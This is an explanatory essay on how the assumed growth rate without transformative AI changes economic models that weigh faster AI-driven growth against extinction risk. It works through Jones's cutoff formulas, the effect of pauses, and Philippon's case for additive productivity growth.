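# Long-run economic growth without transformative AI: what models of AI growth and extinction risk assume

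## What is a growth baseline without advanced AI?

A growth baseline is the path that consumption or output per person would follow if nobody developed transformative AI, or if it arrived much later. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for example by automating nearly all work. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky proposed a version of this definition in 2016. Several economists now ask whether the faster growth such a technology might bring would be worth a chance of human extinction. They need the baseline to work out how much growth the technology would add.

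Every verdict on that question compares two futures. In one of them people build the AI, and either they become far richer or everyone dies. In the other they carry on without it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones put the comparison into a simple form. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare, wrote Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, should adopt the AI if

(1 − δ) × W(with AI) > W(without AI),

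where W is total welfare over all future years and δ is the one-time probability that adoption kills everyone. The baseline is what goes into the right-hand side. Suppose welfare without AI comes to 90 percent of welfare with it. Then the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 10 percent. If a more prosperous baseline lifts the figure to 99 percent, the most the planner accepts is 1 percent.

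A future without AI has dangers too. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people already die every day and that other technologies also bring extinction risks. His simplest comparison ignores growth and compares years of life remaining for the average person, which are 40 without superintelligence and perhaps 1,400 with it. The growth models account for ordinary deaths through the discount rate, explained below, and mostly leave out other extinction risks. This omission probably doesn't matter for their purposes. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a small constant risk from other sources would not change their results much, provided the planner gives the far future less weight than the present.

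### What the baseline includes

The working convention is that existing AI tools stay in use and no transformative system arrives. The baseline therefore includes whatever today's systems add to productivity, just as it includes the gains from electricity and computers.

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts several futures for the United States to 2050. They range from a continuation of the old trend to a benign "singularity", in which machines end scarcity, and to extinction. In a middle case, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which leaves income in 2050 a few thousand dollars per person, or about 3 percent, higher than on trend. Wynne and Derr took the 0.3 points from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, whose median was 1.5 points and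 whose top figure was 3. Even 3 extra points for ten years would raise income by only about 35 percent if growth then fell back to its old rate. That is a large gain, but over a century or two the underlying growth rate matters more.

Tools that speed up research are harder to classify, since they could raise growth for longer. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the cases by whether human thinking remains the bottleneck of production. In their future without an AI takeover, it does, and lasting growth comes from technology that makes human work more productive. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, in production or in research, the bottleneck disappears and output can grow about as fast as people add computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put that rate at 20 to 30 percent a year. Their baseline growth rate, from historical data, is 1.75 percent. They concede that ageing populations,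 diminishing returns to research and the cost of cutting carbon emissions could lower it, and that narrow AI could offset some of the loss.

### Which growth?

"Growth" has several meanings in this literature, and a number that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

Total growth is the growth of everything an economy produces. Growth per person is total growth minus population growth, so if output rises by 2.5 percent in a year and the population by 0.5 percent, output per person rises by about 2 percent. The welfare models use growth per person because they calculate welfare from the individual's standard of living and treat the number of people separately. Strictly, they use consumption per person, which is smaller than output per person. US consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023 (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*), while output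 per person is around $85,000. Investment and government spending make up most of the gap. As long as consumption stays a steady share of output, the two grow at the same rate, and modellers switch freely between them.

Frontier growth is growth of output per person in the technologically leading economies, which economists customarily represent with the United States. World growth includes all other countries too. A poorer country can grow faster than the frontier while it adopts technology and builds capital that richer countries already have, so world output per person can grow faster than American output per person for decades. The frontier also depends on research done outside the United States, because ideas cross borders. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, warns against attributing the growth of a Luxembourg or a Singapore to the discoveries of its own few researchers.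 The extinction models are mismatched on this point, because they consider deaths worldwide but usually take their starting consumption, growth rate and dollar value of a human life from the United States.

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a firm doubles its workers, buildings and machines and its output exactly doubles, its productivity is unchanged. If output more than doubles, productivity has risen, which economists treat as a rough gauge of better technology and organisation. To calculate productivity growth, they subtract the growth of the inputs from the growth of output, weighting each input by its share of income. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year, labour grows by 1 percent, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. The combined inputs then grow by about 1.7 percent, which leaves about 1.3 percent for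 total factor productivity. Output per worker, however, grows by 2 percent, so a model should not use a forecast of productivity growth as if it were a forecast of growth in output per worker.

### Compounding, and three possible paths

Small differences in these rates lead to very large differences in income over time, because growth compounds. Income that grows continuously at rate g is e^(gt) times its starting level after t years, so it doubles about every 35 years at 2 percent and about every 70 years at 1 percent. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts American output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise at an average of about 2 percent a year. The table extends the same calculation to roughly 2100 and 2200.

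| Growth per person, per year | Income after 75 years (today = 1) | Income after 175 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4.5 | 33 |
| 1.75 percent | 3.7 | 21 |
| 1 percent | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 0 percent | 1 | 1 |

The baseline growth rate that Jones chose differs from Growiec and Prettner's by only a quarter of a percentage point, but by 2200 income is more than a third lower under the lower rate.

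The baseline could follow one of three main paths. On the steady path, output per person at the frontier keeps growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has in the United States for about 150 years. The top row of the table then describes the next two centuries. On the slowing path, each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, and research effort cannot grow fast enough to compensate. Growth stays positive but slows, perhaps to 1 percent a year or below. On the stagnating path, the population that supplies the researchers stops growing or shrinks. In the theory Jones sets out, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of that population, so growth fades towards zero.

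### From income to welfare

The welfare gain from a 33-fold rise in income depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists call the curvature of utility and usually write as γ (gamma). An extra $1,000 a year means more to someone living on $10,000 than to someone living on $100,000. In the standard formula, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value to them of an extra dollar by half if γ is 1, and by three quarters if γ is 2.

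That sounds like a difference of degree, but above 1 utility has a ceiling. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and today's American consumption, c, at 1. With γ at 2, his numbers make the utility of a year of life

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Someone at today's consumption level has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no increase can raise it above 7. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and the formula becomes 6 plus the natural logarithm of c. Each doubling then adds about 0.7, so utility has no upper limit.

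With utility capped, ordinary growth would deliver much of the possible gain. Seventy-five years of 2 percent growth would raise utility to about 6.8, more than three quarters of the way from today's level to the maximum. Growth of 1 percent would raise it to about 6.5. With no growth, it would stay at 6, and the entire possible gain would have to come from AI.

Growiec and Prettner test curvature values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. They acknowledge a weakness in the method, which uses the same parameter to describe how willingly a person trades consumption between this year and next and how willingly humanity would risk its own survival. There is no obvious reason why one number should fit both.

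The models also need an effective discount rate, which is the rate at which they shrink future welfare after allowing for impatience, births and deaths. Impatience, or pure time preference, means caring less about something merely because it comes later. Deaths raise the rate because fewer of those now alive will be there to benefit, and births lower it by adding new people who will. Jones uses 2 percent, made up of 1 percent for impatience net of births and 1 percent for mortality. At that rate, a year of welfare counts about half as much 35 years from now as it does today, 22 percent as much 75 years from now, and only 3 percent as much 175 years from now. Growth in the twenty-third century therefore matters fairly little at 2 percent, but it matters much more at 0.2 percent, the lowest rate that Growiec and Prettner consider, because welfare 175 years away then keeps 70 percent of its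 weight.

The discount rate applies to welfare, not money. The curvature of the utility function already accounts for a dollar being worth less to richer descendants, so using a market interest rate would count that effect twice. In a model that adds up the welfare of everyone alive, a population that shrinks by half a percent a year raises the effective discount rate by half a percentage point compared with a constant population. A shrinking population would then affect the baseline twice, by slowing the supply of ideas and by leaving fewer people to enjoy the results. If the planner cares only about average welfare, the second effect disappears. The choice between total and average welfare is an ethical one that can't be settled with growth data.

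Finally, a model that weighs extra consumption against the risk of extinction must value life in units of consumption. American government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, which reflects how people trade money against small risks. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000. Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 more years that a 40-year-old might expect to live, which gives $250,000 a year. He divides this by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person and finds that a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

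The number is sensitive to the consumption figure used. With the $56,000 that Jones used two years later, the same division gives about 4.5. In the formula above, that would lower the utility of a year at today's consumption from 6 to 4.5 and the ceiling from 7 to 5.5. Higher consumption could then add at most 22 percent to present utility, up from 17 percent, and a gamble on AI would look somewhat better.

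The value of a year of life relative to yearly consumption also changes as people get richer. If γ is 2 and Americans today value a year of life at 6 times their yearly consumption, someone who consumes twice as much would value it at 13 times their own consumption, and someone who consumes half as much would value it at only 2.5 times. Jones concludes that people in poor countries would have more reason than people in rich ones to take a risk for growth.

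## How does the assumed baseline change the cost of caution?

The cost of caution is the welfare that people give up by forgoing or delaying transformative AI, before counting the risk they avoid. The better life would be without the AI, the less they give up. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*; working paper November 2023) presents two models of this trade-off. The models have different baselines, and Jones doesn't try another growth rate in either, but his formulas are simple enough for readers to do so.

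### A model with no ordinary growth

In the simpler model, a society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year and humanity faces an annual risk of extinction. Jones sets this risk at 1 percent in his main example, a number he admits he made up. To keep the algebra short, he also assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that survivors consume the same amount from then on.

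Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(0.1T) and leaves humanity with a survival probability of e^(−0.01T). Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as people value the extra growth more than the lives they expect to lose. The planner should therefore keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, g is the growth rate under AI and δ is here the annual risk. An American's year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption today, and g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough for the multiple to reach 10. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. If the curvature of utility, γ, is 2, the multiple reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated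 risk is 4 percent. With an annual risk of 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, and the planner never switches the AI on.

Consumption in this model grows only while the AI is running, so a society that declines the AI stays at today's standard of living for ever. This zero-growth baseline favours the AI in the comparison, because all future growth has to come from it.

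Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds 2 percent annual growth in the years when the AI is off. With almost logarithmic utility and an annual risk of 1 percent, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. Houlden also spreads the growth and the risk over time, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference. The effect is smaller where the AI brings faster growth, since people who have already become extremely rich gain little from another 2 percent a year.

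### Deriving the extinction-risk cutoff

Jones's other model includes ordinary growth from the start. Consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent a year with it. The planner chooses once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. The extinction-risk cutoff is the highest one-time risk at which the planner still adopts.

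The derivation takes only a few steps when γ is 2. Consumption after t years is e^(gt) times today's level, so the utility of a year of life, 7 − 1/c, becomes 7 − e^(−gt). At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, the welfare of all future years adds up to

U(g) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g).

If everyone enjoyed the maximum possible utility for ever, total welfare would be 350. The amount subtracted is the shortfall from that ceiling, which faster growth makes smaller. At 2 percent growth the shortfall is 25 and welfare is 325. At 10 percent the shortfall is 8.3 and welfare is 341.7. The planner adopts the AI if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is greater than 325, so the cutoff is

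δ* = 1 − U(baseline)/U(AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent.

This number is also the cost of caution, because a society that forgoes the AI ends up with 4.9 percent less welfare than if it had adopted the AI and survived.

Faster normal growth lowers the cutoff, as Jones points out, and the reason is easiest to see in his most extreme case. Suppose that a successful AI delivers infinite consumption at once. With γ at 2, his formula then reduces to

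δ* = 1/7 × 1/(1 + g₀/0.02),

where g₀ is baseline growth and 0.02 is the effective discount rate. The 1/7 is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. A planner with no other source of growth would accept a risk of up to 14.3 percent to close it. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, people will come close to the ceiling without the AI, only later. The second factor is then a half, and the cutoff falls to 7.1 percent.

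One of the paper's conclusions holds only if the baseline grows. Jones finds that the cutoff for such a singularity falls to zero as the effective discount rate does, because a planner who cares equally about all generations will not risk an endless future for a one-time gain. When the baseline grows, the advantage of AI fades as ordinary growth brings people towards the same ceiling, while the loss from extinction lasts for ever. But if g₀ is zero, the advantage also lasts for ever. The formula's second factor is then 1 at any discount rate, and the cutoff stays at 14.3 percent however patient the planner is.

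### Cutoffs for other growth rates

The table below applies the formula to baseline growth rates from zero to 3 percent. It uses Jones's effective discount rate of 2 percent, value of life of 6 and AI growth rate of 10 percent, and assumes that AI has no effect on mortality. Jones published only two of the entries, 4.9 and 1.9 percent; the others are new calculations. For nearly logarithmic utility, with γ at 1.01, he reports 35.0 percent, close to the 36.4 percent from the exact logarithmic formula.

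| Baseline growth per year | Cutoff, logarithmic utility | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 45.5 percent | 12.2 percent | 7.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 40.9 percent | 7.3 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 2 percent | 36.4 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 3 percent | 31.8 percent | 3.4 percent | 1.2 percent |

With γ at 2, a planner who expects stagnation accepts two and a half times as much risk as one who expects 2 percent growth. With γ at 3, the ratio is nearly four. A planner with logarithmic utility accepts far more risk at every baseline, but the baseline matters less, and the highest risk they accept is only a fifth lower at 2 percent growth than at zero. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so AI can add a great deal of utility however fast the economy would have grown without it.

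Under logarithmic utility, each percentage point of baseline growth lowers the cutoff by about four and a half points. With γ at 2, the first percentage point lowers it by nearly five points, the second by two and a half and the third by one and a half, so whether the economy would grow by 2 or 3 percent matters much less than whether it would grow by 1 percent or not at all. A path that starts at 2 percent and slows towards zero would give a cutoff between those for 2 percent and zero growth.

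Baseline growth affects the cutoff about as much as the speed of AI growth does. With γ = 2, cutting baseline growth from 2 percent to 1 raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 7.3 percent, while replacing AI growth of 10 percent with an immediate singularity raises it to 7.1. So an economist who argues about whether AI would bring very fast or infinite growth, but takes the 2 percent baseline for granted, may be arguing about the less important number. The value of life matters to a similar degree. If a year of life is worth 4.5 times yearly consumption instead of 6, as the more recent consumption figure implies, the cutoff at a 2 percent baseline rises to about 6.3 percent, roughly what it would be if the multiple stayed at 6 and baseline growth fell to 1.4 percent. Curvature matters more than any of these three assumptions.

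The baseline matters more when the discount rate is lower. At an effective discount rate of 4 percent, with γ still at 2, the cutoff is 5.7 percent for a 2 percent baseline and 10.6 percent for zero growth. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent, the cutoffs are 2.2 and 13.7 percent. The gap widens because a more patient planner gives less weight to the next few decades, when the two paths have had little time to diverge, and more to later centuries, when people are rich under 2 percent growth but no better off than today under zero growth.

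### If AI also lengthens lives

All of these cutoffs assume that AI makes people richer without making them live longer. Jones also considers an AI that halves the annual mortality rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200 in his simplified population. With γ at 2 and a 2 percent baseline, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29.0 percent. It rises because the value of extra years of life has no ceiling, unlike that of extra consumption, and because those years are in the same units as the lives that extinction would take.

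The growth baseline then matters much less in proportion. If it falls from 2 percent to zero, the cutoff rises only from 29.0 to 34.5 percent. Lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate with AI from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the welfare of a successful AI future from about 342 to 458. Most of the gap between that future and the baseline comes from longer lives, and the growth rate without AI has little effect on it.

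Jones assumes that mortality without transformative AI would stay at 1 percent forever even though consumption grows by 2 percent a year, which is a pessimistic combination. If ordinary medical progress would deliver half of the mortality improvement expected from AI, lowering mortality to 0.75 percent at once, the cutoff at a 2 percent growth baseline would fall from 29.0 to 18.5 percent. That is a bigger change than eliminating ordinary economic growth would cause. A model that counts longer lives among the benefits of AI therefore needs a baseline for mortality at least as much as one for growth.

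Births continue at the same rate in this calculation, so lower mortality also enlarges the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare counts the additional people as a gain. Jones shows that the result does not depend on endless population growth. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the steady population, and a planner who maximises total welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent to achieve it. A planner who cared only about average welfare might decide differently.

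### The cost of waiting ten years

Most proposals for caution would delay advanced AI rather than give it up. To see how much the baseline matters for a delay, suppose a society pauses for ten years, grows at the baseline rate during the pause, and then gets the same 10 percent growth it could have had immediately. The discount rate and the value of life are unchanged.

With γ at 2 and 2 percent baseline growth, the pause widens the gap between lifetime utility and its ceiling from 8.3 to 13.8, which lowers welfare from 341.7 to 336.2, a loss of 1.6 percent. If there is no growth during the pause, the loss is 2.2 percent. The table gives the losses for shorter and longer delays, all of which are new calculations except the 4.9 percent.

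| Length of delay | γ = 2, baseline 2 percent | γ = 2, baseline zero | Logarithmic utility, baseline 2 percent | Logarithmic utility, baseline zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.19 percent | 0.24 percent | 0.72 percent | 0.90 percent |
| 10 years | 1.6 percent | 2.2 percent | 6.6 percent | 8.2 percent |
| 50 years | 4.2 percent | 7.7 percent | 23.0 percent | 28.7 percent |
| For ever | 4.9 percent | 12.2 percent | 36.4 percent | 45.5 percent |

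The baseline matters more for giving up AI than for a short delay. Ten years of 2 percent growth raise consumption by about 22 percent, which an economy growing at 10 percent achieves in two years. After a ten-year pause, a society that kept growing at 2 percent is therefore eight years behind where it would have been without the pause, and one that stagnated is ten years behind, a fairly small difference. After a fifty-year pause, the lags are forty and fifty years, and the society that kept growing is also much closer to the utility ceiling when AI arrives.

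These costs allow a rough test of whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose adopting AI today would carry a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and a 2 percent baseline, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if safety research in those years cut the risk to about 2.9 percent or less. With a stagnant baseline, the risk would have to fall to 2.2 percent. In both cases the required fall in risk is smaller than the cost in the table, because everyone lives through the ten years before facing the risk.

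Houlden studies pauses in the version of the model where society can switch the AI off again. AI growth is 30 percent a year, the annual risk while the AI runs is 1 percent, and ordinary growth is 2 percent. A six-month pause lowers the annual risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause reduces welfare, because the loss from delaying such fast growth outweighs the gain in safety. It raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future. Six months of waiting can produce a gain that large because the AI would then run for decades at the lower annual risk.

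Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause cuts it to 0.27 percent. The original results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only under rather favourable assumptions. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had found local optima, choices that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found more cases in which the planner should pause, but the published table still shows the old results, so its zeros are poor evidence against pausing.

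### A fixed baseline of 1.75 percent

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner compare many more futures than Jones does, including some in which extinction comes decades after an AI takes over. They vary the curvature of utility, the discount rate and the growth rate under AI (from 5 to 40 percent) in their tables, but keep baseline growth at 1.75 percent throughout.

The central case assumes a utility curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent a year. The planner then accepts a risk of immediate extinction of up to 0.28 percent. This cutoff rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2. The table gives the central cutoff as the fraction 0.0028, but one passage of the text misprints it as 0.0028 percent.

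The paper measures consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival. A starting value of 47,000 reproduces its published cutoffs almost exactly, so we can use that value to recalculate them for other baselines. In the central case, lowering baseline growth from 1.75 percent to zero raises the cutoff from 0.28 to 0.38 percent. With a discount rate of 0.2 percent instead of 3 percent, the same change raises it from 0.08 to 0.46 percent, nearly sixfold. The baseline again matters more to a patient planner, but all of these cutoffs are below half a percent.

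The starting value of 47,000 is also why the cutoffs are so far below Jones's. It looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put the survival minimum at a dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, someone that far above the minimum has more than 99 percent of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same growth rates, discount rate and curvature would give a cutoff of about 16 percent. The baseline changes Growiec and Prettner's central result only modestly, far less than the value they place on life does.

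In the central case, the planner would accept certain extinction in return for fast growth until then only if the extinction came at least 196 years after the AI takes over. With a stagnant baseline, the threshold would be about 185 years. Even a large change in the baseline moves the date by only about a decade because, at a 3 percent discount rate, welfare nearly two centuries away counts for very little.

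The baseline determines the result in one part of the tables, where curvature is 0.7 and the planner discounts the future at only 0.2 percent a year. At that curvature, utility has no upper limit, and in the long run it grows at 0.3 times the growth rate of consumption, so baseline growth of 1.75 percent raises it by about 0.5 percent a year. Because this exceeds the discount rate, each later year adds more to the total than the one before, and welfare without AI is infinite. The planner then rejects any AI that will end in extinction on a definite date, however distant. A gamble on immediate extinction can't be evaluated, because expected welfare is infinite with or without it.

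This happens only because baseline growth exceeds about 0.67 percent, which is the discount rate divided by 0.3. At a baseline of half a percent, welfare without AI is finite, while welfare with a successful AI is infinite even at the lowest AI growth rate in the tables. The planner should then accept any immediate risk short of certain extinction. This reversal is a good reason not to rely on utility without a ceiling when the discount rate is very low, but if a modeller does, the choice of baseline can decide the result.

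### Is the world without AI safe?

So far the baseline has affected only how rich people are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that studies of this trade-off use static settings in which stagnation carries no risk. But nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. If the present level of technology carries some risk of catastrophe each year, a society that stagnates faces that risk every year. At 0.1 percent a year, its chance of survival is about 90 percent over a century and 37 percent over a thousand years, and it falls toward zero over longer periods.

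An earlier version of the argument, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), models how growth could reduce this danger. It assumes that each level of technology has its own annual risk. A society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so it faces half the total risk there. Faster progress therefore raises the chance of long-run survival if later technologies eventually become safe enough, and makes no difference to it otherwise, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed.

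As people get richer, they also become willing to spend more on safety, because giving up a little consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The annual risk may then rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some industrialising countries. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

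With γ at 2 and a 2 percent growth baseline, Jones's cutoff would nearly double, from 4.9 to 9.6 percent, if the world without AI faced a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes and a successful AI would end that risk. If the AI left the other risks as they were, the cutoff would hardly move, so the objection is strongest if AI would make the rest of the world safer. Growiec and Prettner doubt that anyone can assume this. AI might help to produce vaccines and enforce disarmament, but it might also help someone design a pathogen or make a nuclear war more likely.

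The argument is also a weaker case for building AI quickly than it may appear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse a balanced acceleration of all technology, but acknowledge that a society might do better to speed up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens. They also distinguish the continuing danger of living with a technology from the danger of the transition to it. If developing a technology carries a fixed one-time risk, developing it sooner does not reduce that risk, but never developing it avoids it. The extinction risk in Jones's model is of this kind. In a passage from the 2025 version, quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, they add that faster growth can even increase transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionately with the pace of experiments.

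Their objection keeps the risk from AI the same but changes the value of the alternative. It could also make the difference between baselines larger than it appears in the tables. If a stagnant world would forever face a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction that successful AI would end, the cutoff for γ = 2 is 16.4 percent. If ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would soon make the world safe without AI, the cutoff stays close to 4.9 percent.

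## Why do most models assume growth of about 2 percent a year?

The 2 percent figure comes from US history. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, plots American income per person since about 1880 on a ratio scale, where steady growth makes a straight line. A line rising 2 percent a year fits the data for almost the whole period. Income fell far below the line in the Great Depression and rose above it in the Second World War, but returned to it both times. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, and Jones points out that growth did not speed up with any of them.

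The fit is looser than such a chart suggests, because a logarithmic scale makes large errors at high incomes look small. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, fitted an exponential curve to about 130 years of American output per person and found that it missed the latest figure, about $60,000, by about $8,000. A quadratic curve, on which percentage growth eventually declines, fitted slightly better. The long record is therefore compatible with a constant 2 percent or with a rate that has been slowly falling for some time.

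### Recent decades

A slowdown is easier to see in total factor productivity. One widely used American series, which leaves out the effect of better schooling, shows productivity growing by around 2 percent a year in the early 1950s and by only 0.5 percent a year after 2010. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report an average of 1.2 percent a year for American private business from 1950 to 2023. Better technology also encourages investment, so productivity growth of 1.2 percent can support growth of about 1.8 percent in output per worker, close to the usual assumption of 2 percent. Productivity growth of 0.5 percent would support only about 0.75 percent, not counting any gain from schooling.

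Western Europe and Japan have slowed more. To compare countries, Philippon measures each one's yearly rise in productivity as a percentage of the American level in 1947.

| Average yearly rise in total factor productivity | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The euro area and Japan were catching up with the United States before 1990, so some slowdown was to be expected, but Philippon argues that they slowed more than the end of catch-up would explain. In the United States, the yearly rise was slightly larger in absolute terms after 1990 than before, but because the level was much higher, the rise amounted to only about 1 percent a year by 2019.

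### Why a stable average is weak evidence

A forecast to 2100 covers about 75 years, and the American record since the 1870s contains only two separate spans of that length. Economists also chose the United States to represent the frontier after it had succeeded. Before that, they would have chosen Britain. Philippon's estimates imply that British income per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year from 1650 to 1830 and about 0.9 percent from then until the First World War. Someone who extrapolated either rate would have badly underestimated growth in the twentieth century. The 2 percent rate comes from one country in one period, and nothing in the record explains why it should last.

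The stability is also odd, given how much else was changing. In 1995 Charles Jones drew attention to the fact that research effort had increased and productivity growth had not. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, set out the equation behind his argument, in which the yearly addition to technology is

dA/dt = A^φ × L,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps people to find more. (Callum Jones works at the Federal Reserve Board and is not the Charles Jones of the extinction models.) Standard growth theory set φ at 1. In that case the percentage growth of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, and a large increase in their number should have brought a large increase in growth. Since it hadn't, φ had to be below 1, and growing research effort had been holding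 the growth rate up. The next section examines that inference.

Rising education may also have sustained growth. Philippon warns that the twentieth century's gains in schooling may be impossible to repeat. He also cites Hsieh and others, who attribute 20 to 40 percent of the growth in American output per worker over about sixty years to better use of talent. This happened as women and black men entered occupations that had largely excluded them, and a country can remove such barriers only once.

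Jones suggests that great inventions such as electricity and computers may have kept growth from slowing. If so, steady growth in the future would require more inventions as important as these.

### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

Philippon draws a stronger conclusion, that productivity never grew exponentially in the first place. Textbook theory has it growing by a constant percentage, so that after τ years

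A(t + τ) = A(t) × (1 + g)^τ.

He proposes that it grows by a constant amount b:

A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ.

If we set American productivity in 1947 to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of 2.45 percent at the start, half that rate once productivity had doubled about forty years later, and about 1 percent after sixty years. On this view, there was no productivity slowdown to explain, because economists were wrong to expect productivity to grow by a constant percentage each year rather than a constant amount.

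Living standards would still rise by more each year, because firms invest in more capital per worker as productivity improves. If capital earns about a third of income, output per worker rises in proportion to productivity to the power 1.5. But its percentage growth rate would shrink towards zero.

Growth by a constant percentage each year (exponential) and growth by a constant amount (additive) look almost the same over a few decades, so Philippon compared their forecasts. Fitted to data from 1947 to 1983, the additive model predicted the level of productivity from 1984 to 2019 well, while the exponential model's predictions were far too high. He then repeated the test for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the estimated trend each year and forecasting ten years ahead. The additive forecasts were more accurate in every country, and the typical error of the exponential forecasts was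 30 to 60 percent larger.

Callum Jones and his co-authors ran a harder test of the idea. They began with a 90 percent probability that American growth was exponential, let the trend drift over time in both models, and updated the probability according to how well each model had predicted productivity ten years ahead. The data hardly changed the probability until about the 1970s. After that the additive model's probability rose, and by 2022 it was close to 1. The result was the same for most of the other countries, though it was ambiguous for China. Professional forecasters appear to have reached a similar view without the theory, since their ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992 fit the additive model better than the exponential one.

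A commenter in an online thread, *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, summarises a critique from the forum LessWrong that exponential curves do better over longer periods and that the additive model's recent success has more to do with its assumptions about random errors. The point about errors partly applies to the 2026 test. In the additive model, the typical shock stays the same size as the economy grows, while in the exponential model it grows in proportion. American productivity growth became much steadier in percentage terms after the Second World War, so the additive model may have come out as more probable because it described the shocks better, whatever the trend. But it also does better when the forecasts are compared only by how far their central values missed.

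The result also depends on the measure of productivity. Philippon's series is close to a straight line if it includes the effect of schooling. Without schooling, the yearly gains show a slight downward trend that is not statistically significant. A different measure, which treats technology as multiplying labour alone, is close to a straight line only without schooling. If that measure is right and schooling stops improving, output per worker would eventually rise by the same amount every year instead of by growing amounts. The data do not clearly favour either measure.

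The amount that the additive model treats as constant has risen over time, which matters most for a long forecast. Philippon finds that it more than tripled in the United States around 1930, as industry put electricity and the combustion engine to full use, and he finds earlier jumps in Britain around 1650 and 1830. Over a long period, a series of increasingly steep straight lines looks much like an exponential curve, which would explain why exponential models do better over such periods. Callum Jones and colleagues claim only that the additive model is a useful approximation and acknowledge that they could not reject a gently accelerating path. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper, they describe American growth as "conditionally additive".

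### The two paths to 2100

Philippon's American figures for 2020 show how much the two theories differ. On an index where 1947 is 1, productivity was 3 and growing by either 1.2 percent or 0.027 points a year, depending on the theory. The table converts both to output per person, assuming that capital keeps pace and hours per person stay the same, and also shows the customary 2 percent.

| Path | Growth in 2020 | Growth in 2100 | Output per person in 2060 (2020 = 1) | Output per person in 2100 (2020 = 1) |
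|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential productivity | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Additive productivity | 1.4 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.6 | 2.3 |

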